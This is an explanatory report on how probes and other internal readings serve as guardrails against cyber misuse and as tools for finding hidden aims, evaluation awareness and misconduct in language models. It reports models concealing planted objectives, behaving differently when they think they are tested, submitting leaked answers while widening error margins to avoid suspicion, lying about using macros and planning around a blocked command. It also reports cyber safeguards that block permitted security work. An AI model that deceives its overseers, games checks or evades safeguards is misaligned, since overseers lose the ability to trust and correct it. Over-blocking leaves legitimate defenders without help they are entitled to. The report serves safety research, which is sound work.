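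Whether a change persists depends on where it is made. A steering vector has no effect on a copy of the model run without it. Changes to the weights are carried over when the weights are copied, but later training can alter them. A developer would need to repeat the tests after further training on unrelated tasks, and over the long sequences of actions that agents now carry out. Fel and colleagues warn that an intervention that leaves the monitor intact in a short run may damage it in a longer one.

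The hardest requirement to meet is working in new situations. Chess differs from Countdown, but both tests involve a text file that the model has been told not to open. A more demanding test would use the model trained on Countdown as a coding agent, in an environment chosen only after training had finished, and check whether it repairs a broken function or rewrites the failing test. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on much larger models, because Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for frontier models.

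## Can internal readings work as guardrails against cyber misuse?

Fel and colleagues used a probe's readings to adjust the rewards in training. A developer can also run the probe while customers use the finished model, without changing the model, and stop or review the requests that score highly. Google and Anthropic both use probes this way to catch cyber misuse. Such misuse is hard for a guardrail to catch because attackers make much the same requests as security staff and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programmers.

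### Refusals, text classifiers and probes

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. The refusal can depend on anything in the conversation, takes effect when the model answers, and requires no extra computation when the model runs. But training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic found this with Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current refusal training too fragile to be a sufficient defence.

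A text classifier is a second model that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and can stop the exchange before or during the answer. Developers can retrain it or adjust its threshold without changing the main model, but they have to pay to run it on every exchange. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A monitor as capable as the main model could double the running cost, according to Kramár and colleagues.

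A probe applies a small formula to activations that the main model already computes in order to answer, so the formula is the only extra work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation this saves. If a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a linear probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe can score each token in the prompt or the answer as soon as the model has processed it. However, it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers have to train a new probe for each new model.

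### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect, from the prompt alone, whether a user of Gemini 2.5 Flash was asking for help with a cyber attack. The probes read the activations at every token, at one layer in the middle of the model. The training mixture they list contains 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 conversations that turn into attacks over several turns. Security experts labelled the short attack requests. They also put together a set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a past breach happened.

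The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. For example, the ordinary requests came from a different Google product. The researchers also set the alarm threshold on requests unrelated to coding, then tested it on coding requests. The biggest difference was length. The short attack requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000. The researchers could train on such long prompts, but the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory, and training became 22 times as expensive. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

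The difficulty is in combining a probe's token scores into a single score for the prompt. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose that the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 4 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

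An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight. If each of the request's 50 tokens has a weight of 1,000 and every other token has a weight of 1, the request accounts for 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt, it accounts for about 5%, and the weighted average is −0.74. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design uses the highest score instead of an average:

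f(S) = Σ max over j of (v_h · y_j), summed over the heads h

Here y_j is the activations at token j after a small two-layer network transforms them, and each head h has its own learned direction v_h. Adding harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum, but each one could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. When the researchers trained an attention probe and switched it to maxima for testing, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

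As a compromise, the researchers chose a design for further experiments that takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, while a request of a dozen words is still long enough to fill a window. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It searched through about 2,500 designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax by itself.

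The main error rates were as follows. The Gemini models in the first two rows classified the prompts as text, following a written instruction.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security requests | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
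| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe switched to maxima | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
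| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% |

No classifier is best on every measure. To compare them, Kramár and colleagues combined three error rates into one weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests. The weighted error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.64% for the selected probe and 6.18% for the averaging probe. Kramár and colleagues write that one of the new probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash has a lower weighted error than every probe.

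The ranking also depends on how the errors are weighted. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and set the threshold accordingly, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%, but the probe missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Some of the test groups also seem to be small. Nearly all the published rates for harmless security requests are multiples of 1/149, so a rate of 6.7% would be ten requests. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the best probes are about as accurate as the prompted models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it doesn't support ranking one above the other.

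The probe's design mattered much more than its random starting point. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. This typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the averaging probe's. The new designs help mainly when the data differ from the training data. On ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, where training and test data came from the same source, a plain attention probe did just as well.

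All the classifiers still had problems with deliberate attempts to get past them, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved this.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

A developer can combine a cheap probe with a more expensive language model. Kramár and colleagues did this by giving the probe two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. A combination could also outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

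Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the system's error, even though Flash is a better classifier than the probe. This happened because the two make different mistakes, and when the probe's score is extreme, it is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro worked worse than pairing it with Flash at every cost level. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact best setting is uncertain.

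These findings informed the probes Google has since added to the customer-facing versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from the test sets, not customer traffic. The study also covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well such a probe would work on an answer that becomes harmful halfway through.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues addressed that problem in the same month, although their system guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyber misuse. Their probe rescores the exchange after every token of the answer, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange begins with small talk, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat small talk as a sign of harm.

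To avoid this, they weight the error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_t′), summed over all tokens t′

where z_t is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If the scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 3, the third receives 99.5% of the weight. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for considering the beginning harmless. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily. The averaging reduces false alarms further. One token with a score of 8 among fifteen with a score of −2 gives an average of −1.4, which is still on the harmless side.

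In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation that a single text classifier would need to read every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, but no attack that worked on all the target questions.

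The probe mainly reduced computing costs. It did not reduce false alarms on live traffic, since an earlier two-stage version with a small text classifier in place of the probe would have refused only 0.036% of requests. But it improved detection on a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attempts, where averaging its score with a text classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

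### From monitoring to blocking

Anthropic introduced probes specifically for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the announcement, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had helped find more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, an ability the company expected to interest attackers. The probes would help its staff track and respond to misuse. The company might also start blocking traffic in real time, which Carlini and colleagues admitted would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". They gave no error rates. Anthropic combined probe monitoring with access only for vetted partners for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary of its safety documentation, *Section 3*.

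Anthropic later began blocking requests in real time. For Claude Fable 5, it divided cyber requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its defences and find the gaps. They are meant to usually allow low-risk uses and always allow benign ones, such as debugging or installing patches. In practice they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold for blocking low. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5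 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Claude Opus 5 uses the two-stage design for cyber requests. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI, describes a probe that screens the activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model. The rules are somewhat looser than for Fable 5 in that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, penetration testing and writing exploits are still off limits, according to SecurityWeek. For the latest generally available models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work".

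### Why two stages help, and whom they fail

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It passes everything it flags to a text classifier, which detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful share |
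|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| After the text classifier | 855 | about 100 | 90% |

Harmless requests are so common that, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than nine out of ten of the probe's alarms are false. The second stage, a text classifier, removes nearly all of these false alarms but misses 45 harmful requests that the probe caught, bringing the total missed to 145. Running the classifier alone on all 10 million requests would catch 950 harmful ones but also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. In the two-stage system, it processes only about 10,900 requests.

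The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. If they tend to be wrong about the same requests, the second stage removes fewer false alarms. For example, if the text classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless requests that the probe flagged, about 3,000 harmless requests remain, and only 22% of the final alarms are correct. A similar correlation would help with harmful requests, because the attacks that the probe catches would tend to be the obvious ones, and the classifier would catch more than 95% of them.

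Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attempts to get past the safeguards, the rankings from a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those from two text classifiers. This is some evidence for combining a probe with a text classifier, but the two are not necessarily independent, and the comparison did not cover false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The Gemini results suggest that shared false alarms would fall mostly on harmless requests about security. On these requests, the selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 14.1%. Even if their errors within this group were independent, a system that blocked whatever both flagged would block 0.067 × 0.141, or just under 1%, of such requests. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests in the two-stage example were of this kind, about 945 would be blocked, far more than the 100 in the table,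 which assumes an overall rate of 0.001%. Kramár and colleagues chose these requests for their resemblance to attacks, so the rate for everyday security work is probably lower. Still, a system can have a very low overall false-alarm rate while most of its errors fall on a small group of users.

A real system may use very different settings, as Anthropic's weapons classifier does. Out of 10 million requests, its probe would send 550,000 to the next stage, rather than 10,900, and the system would refuse about 5,000. If only 1,000 of the requests were harmful, at least 4,000 of those refusals would be mistakes. A loose first stage lets fewer attacks through, so it makes sense when its alarms lead only to some extra computation.

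### Security researchers and verified access

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how a product engineer asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the cyber safeguards stopped the work and referred him to a form for requesting an exemption. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, so the safeguards seem to have blocked permitted work. This is one person's account, and he did not name the Claude model. An attacker could switch to an open-weight model just as easily, if it were capable enough, which limits what such a guardrail can achieve.

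Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. Anthropic notes that penetration testing differs from a real attack in who does the work and with whose permission. The prompt may omit that information or state it falsely, and a probe cannot recover from the activations a fact that the model was never given. Developers therefore need another source of information about the user.

Anthropic's answer is its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access permits analysing malware, investigating incidents, and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds penetration testing of systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids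 and telephone networks. Anthropic reviews each of these organisations together with the US government.

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without any safeguards as 67.6%, so the model performs about equally well under the top two tiers on this test.

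These results show that the settings differ as intended. But the benchmark consists of attack operations, which someone with Defense Access is not supposed to carry out, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest work. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish false-alarm rates on the incident reports, malware samples and code reviews that defenders work with.

Verification also has drawbacks. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier that covers penetration testing. Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can check for misuse, which may be difficult for firms that handle confidential material. They also need separate approval to use their access on a client's systems. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation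 operates in, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants and that approved users might still be blocked.

Participants in Project Glasswing, an earlier access scheme that is now part of the programme, used Claude Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. A guardrail that stops attackers from using such a model may also leave vulnerabilities undiscovered in the systems of people who never apply for access.

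There is less evidence about how much harm the guardrails prevent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for such work. Those safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the lack of cases could also be because Fable and Mythos were newer, because access to some of the Mythos models was restricted, or because Anthropic didn't notice the misuse.

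### Is this mechanistic interpretability?

The Gemini probes work without anyone knowing which computation in the model produces the signal. Researchers chose the probe designs, including one that AlphaEvolve wrote, by measuring their errors, so they did not need to explain how Gemini recognises an attack.

Such a probe therefore does not count as mechanistic interpretability under Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires causal claims supported by interventions. The Gemini probe might respond to a representation of harmful intent, to the vocabulary of computer security, or to both. Kramár and colleagues' explanation of why averaging fails on long prompts covers the probe's arithmetic but not Gemini's computations.

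There is also a case for counting these probes as interpretability. Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, and Kramár and colleagues describe the monitors as an adaptation of that tool. They list interpretability among the study's keywords, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is a co-author. A successful probe also shows that the model's middle layer contains easily extracted information that helps distinguish attacks. On this broader view, a tool's practical usefulness is no reason to exclude it from the field.

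The narrower answer seems more accurate, because a probe in production reads the results of the model's computations without explaining how the model produces them. Such probes are a success for white-box monitoring, which uses access to the model's internals, and for research that began in interpretability.

An explanation could still help with the false alarms. If researchers changed only the representation of harmful intent and the probe's score hardly moved, they would know that the probe was relying on something else, perhaps security vocabulary. They could then add training examples in which defenders and attackers use the same words. Ordinary error analysis might lead them to the same remedy, so to be worth the extra work, the explanation would have to reveal problems sooner or reveal ones that the test sets miss.

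## Can internal readings reveal hidden aims or misconduct?

Screening requests does little when the trouble comes from the model itself, so testers have to examine the model, usually by giving it many tasks in which it could misbehave and counting how often it does. The count is informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real work.

Suppose a coding agent rewrites failing tests in 4% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as evaluations. Testers give it 500 tasks. If it classifies them all as real, the testers will see about 20 cases. If it classifies 90% of them as evaluations, they will see about two and estimate the rate at 0.4%. Running ten times as many tasks would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4%.

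Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, calls this the biggest challenge in the company's alignment assessments. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for instance by using the system prompt and tools of its real coding product and by rejecting implausible messages from the simulated user. Another approach is to read the model's activations, which might show that it takes a scenario to be a test or reveal an aim that its words leave out. To find out whether such readings can reveal an aim, researchers have had to make models whose hidden aims they already know.

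### A planted objective

Amodei described an alignment audit that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. An alignment audit is a systematic search for unintended aims or behaviour in a trained model. The researchers deliberately fine-tuned a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a misaligned objective, and three of the four Anthropic teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Planting the objective was hard, and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes the training tactics as heavy-handed. Even then, the model readily confessed the objective until the researchers gave it intensive further training not to. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small accidents in its normal training are unlikely to produce a model with a consistent, well-hidden aim.

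The result does not show how much the internal readings contributed. Amodei credits interpretability tools with some of the successes, but the investigators also used behavioural techniques. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out knowledge that a model has learned to withhold when answering as the assistant.

Anthropic has since run other exercises, mostly with an automated agent that talks to the model and examines its behaviour. The agent identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given to versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the system prompt. In another exercise, four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 had become misaligned in a realistic imitation of Anthropic's training, and the agent rated them as less well aligned than the corresponding normal models. In a third, a person working with an agent identified all three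 saboteurs among five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The 2025 exercise is still the only one in which Anthropic worked hard to hide the flaw.

### Audit benchmarks

A test on one model with one objective cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

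The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that only gave examples of unrevealing answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

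The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each tool. Some of the overall results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
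|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many replies with openings chosen by the auditor | 51.6% |
| Many messages written in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each uses a second language model to write varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from trying more prompts.

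The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and one kind of steering. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

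A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, could not tell useful readings from noise, or did not use those readings to guess correctly. A more capable auditor might do better with the same readings, so the results depend partly on Haiku 4.5's skill as an auditor.

The benchmark may also have favoured black-box tools because ordinary chat was enough to reliably identify some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion. *Pando* (2026) addresses a related problem, which it calls the elicitation confounder. If an auditor does better with a white-box tool, the reason may be that using the tool drew more answers from the model. *Pando* therefore gives black-box and white-box methods the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model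 explains its behaviour faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted biases. Black-box audits tended to succeed more on models whose chain of thought more often openly used the bias when it affected the answer, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools thus work best on models that reveal their biases in their reasoning, which a competent deceiver presumably would not do.

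This is a reason to develop white-box tools, but the existing ones have not yet shown the expected advantage. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools that helped on easy models often made the agent perform worse on the models that hid their behaviour best. The results in *Activation Oracles* (2025) are more favourable. On three tasks where a model kept a secret, the oracles did better than all earlier interpretability methods, though on one only by 59% to 52%. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three. These tasks are narrower than a search for an unknown aim, because the investigator knows that there is a secret and what kind of thing to ask about.

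### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also applied these tools to models in which nobody planted anything. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety documentation published with the model, Anthropic reports how often the model recognised behavioural tests as tests. Anthropic calls this awareness verbalized if the model mentions it in its answer or chain of thought, and unverbalized if only the internal readings suggest it.

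The main instrument was an activation verbalizer, a relative of the activation oracle. Anthropic's researchers trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to take the activations at a single token and describe their content in a sentence or two. They removed every transcript in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant", which marks the start of the model's turn. They chose this token because the model often stores information about its coming answer there. Another language model then checked whether the description mentioned an evaluation.

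Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. The share is higher for whole conversations because a conversation counts if even one turn shows awareness. According to Anthropic's summary, in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This agrees with a more detailed count, in which 71.3% of separate conversation branches showed no unverbalized awareness.

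As a control, the researchers looked at 465 transcripts from real use of Anthropic's coding tool. The verbalizer reported unverbalized awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%), so it does not report such awareness indiscriminately. But the control transcripts were of coding work, while the tests included threats of shutdown and discoveries of crime. Anthropic acknowledges that the verbalizer might raise more false alarms in real situations with such high stakes.

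The researchers also built a probe from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic has the most confidence in cases that both instruments flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium. Its visible reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The reading does not show whether the model would also have refused a request it took to be real.

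### What changed when researchers suppressed it

Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from awareness of being tested or observed to find out whether that awareness affected its behaviour. They used directions for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Because steering itself can disturb a model, they also subtracted directions unrelated to safety as a comparison, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

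Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic had run the same kind of test on Opus 4.6 two months earlier. According to its *System Card* (2026) for that model, suppressing one of the four directions clearly increased misbehaviour, again mainly by making the model more likely to help with misuse. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. In separate scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

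These increases have two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it classifies a situation as a test, in which case ordinary tests understate its misconduct. Or it may use signs of a test to help recognise malicious requests, since both often involve a contrived story. The same signs would then help it recognise real misuse, so the suppression would have removed part of a useful defence. Anthropic leaves both explanations open.

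The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, it almost eliminated Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested, but an activation oracle's outputs still often indicated unverbalized awareness. This measure could overstate awareness, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the model as aware if the oracle's output mentioned an evaluation for any of them. If an oracle wrongly did so for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of answers (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) from a model with no awareness. The fall in the rate under steering is therefore better evidence than the rate itself.

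### Readings taken during misconduct

Anthropic also used internal readings to look for misconduct while training Mythos Preview. The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features that represented concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means). They flagged a transcript if its highest activation of a feature was in the top 1% of a reference set. A program based on Claude then removed uninteresting cases, such as when the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

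In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. It emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label summarises the texts on which the feature is usually active and does not show that the model felt guilty. The practical concern was that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

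Internal readings can distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. An earlier version of the model was forbidden to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

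In that case, the chain of thought was enough to expose the cover-up, because the model wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In other cases, the text revealed less. During training, for example, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable to its code stating that it had used none. The verbalizer and the autoencoder both suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although it had written nothing about one. The researchers did not test whether this hidden reasoning had caused the false statement.

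Two readings of the same episode can also support different conclusions. After a safety classifier blocked a command, an earlier version of the model planned a way around the block. Autoencoder features for secrecy and policy violation were active, which seems to suggest that the model knew it was doing something wrong. According to the verbalizer, however, the model regarded its solution as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check but did not show that the model considered this wrong.

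Another weakness of an alarm based on such features is that a strong signal for rule-breaking can precede either a violation or a refusal. When the researchers steered the model along features connected with forbidden actions, it became more likely to carry out the action in some contexts. In others it became more likely to stop, apparently because the rule was now more prominent in its processing.

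The most worrying behaviours of Mythos Preview, such as reckless attempts to get around restrictions, emerged only during internal use, which Anthropic was monitoring. Before staff could use the model as an agent, the company had tested it for 24 hours, with behavioural audits that included a version whose awareness of being tested was suppressed. These tests missed the behaviours because they contained too few of the long agent sessions in which the problems occurred, and reading the activations cannot make up for leaving a situation untested. Interpretability researchers later helped explain the incidents, but others had already found them.

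### Activations and the chain of thought

The chain of thought is easier to obtain and read than internal readings. Its main weakness is that the model may leave things out. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately, and it does not consider monitoring the text a generally reliable way to detect whether a model is attempting harm.

Anthropic does rely on a weaker claim, that a model has not reasoned about a subject in a long series of steps if the subject never appears in its text. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can take before it writes the next one. To work through a long plan, the model has to write down intermediate steps. It could still carry out a short dishonest calculation entirely in its activations.

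The inference fails if the model hides information in its choice of words or punctuation. To check for this, Anthropic took two copies of Opus 4.6 from before its chat training and fine-tuned them on 11,000 solutions to maths problems. One copy learned from the original chains of thought, and the other from paraphrases by Claude Sonnet 4, which would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition. The model therefore seems to have used the ordinary meaning of its text, at least in mathematics.

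Other findings show why a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Opus 4.6 can benefit a little from meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, in place of written reasoning, so some of its computation is unrelated to the words. When researchers told models to carry out a secret side task, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. An early version of Mythos Preview could do substantially more reasoning between tokens than its predecessor, which makes it more plausible that a model could think strategically without writing anything down.

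Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning uninformative, just as training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error caused the rewards for Opus 4.6 to take its reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Another error may have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning. Anthropic has never used the autoencoder features as a direct training signal, but it did fix some of the training problems they revealed. A little information about the readings may therefore have reached the training indirectly, a risk Amodei warned about.

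Researchers can read activations without relying on what the model writes, but they need another instrument to interpret them, and that instrument can be wrong. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer's output may include made-up details, and it puts more trust in concepts that recur across several tokens. By contrast, the chain of thought is the model's own output, and the model's later steps may depend on it. The two sources are most useful together. If the text looks innocent but the activations suggest concealment, investigators have a reason to look more closely, and they can then intervene to find out which reading is right.

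### How far safety conclusions rest on internal evidence

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of its own. It relied on several kinds of evidence, including behavioural tests, the limits of the model's abilities, its similarity to earlier models and the monitoring of real use. Internal evidence played a supporting role. Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them, and compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying.

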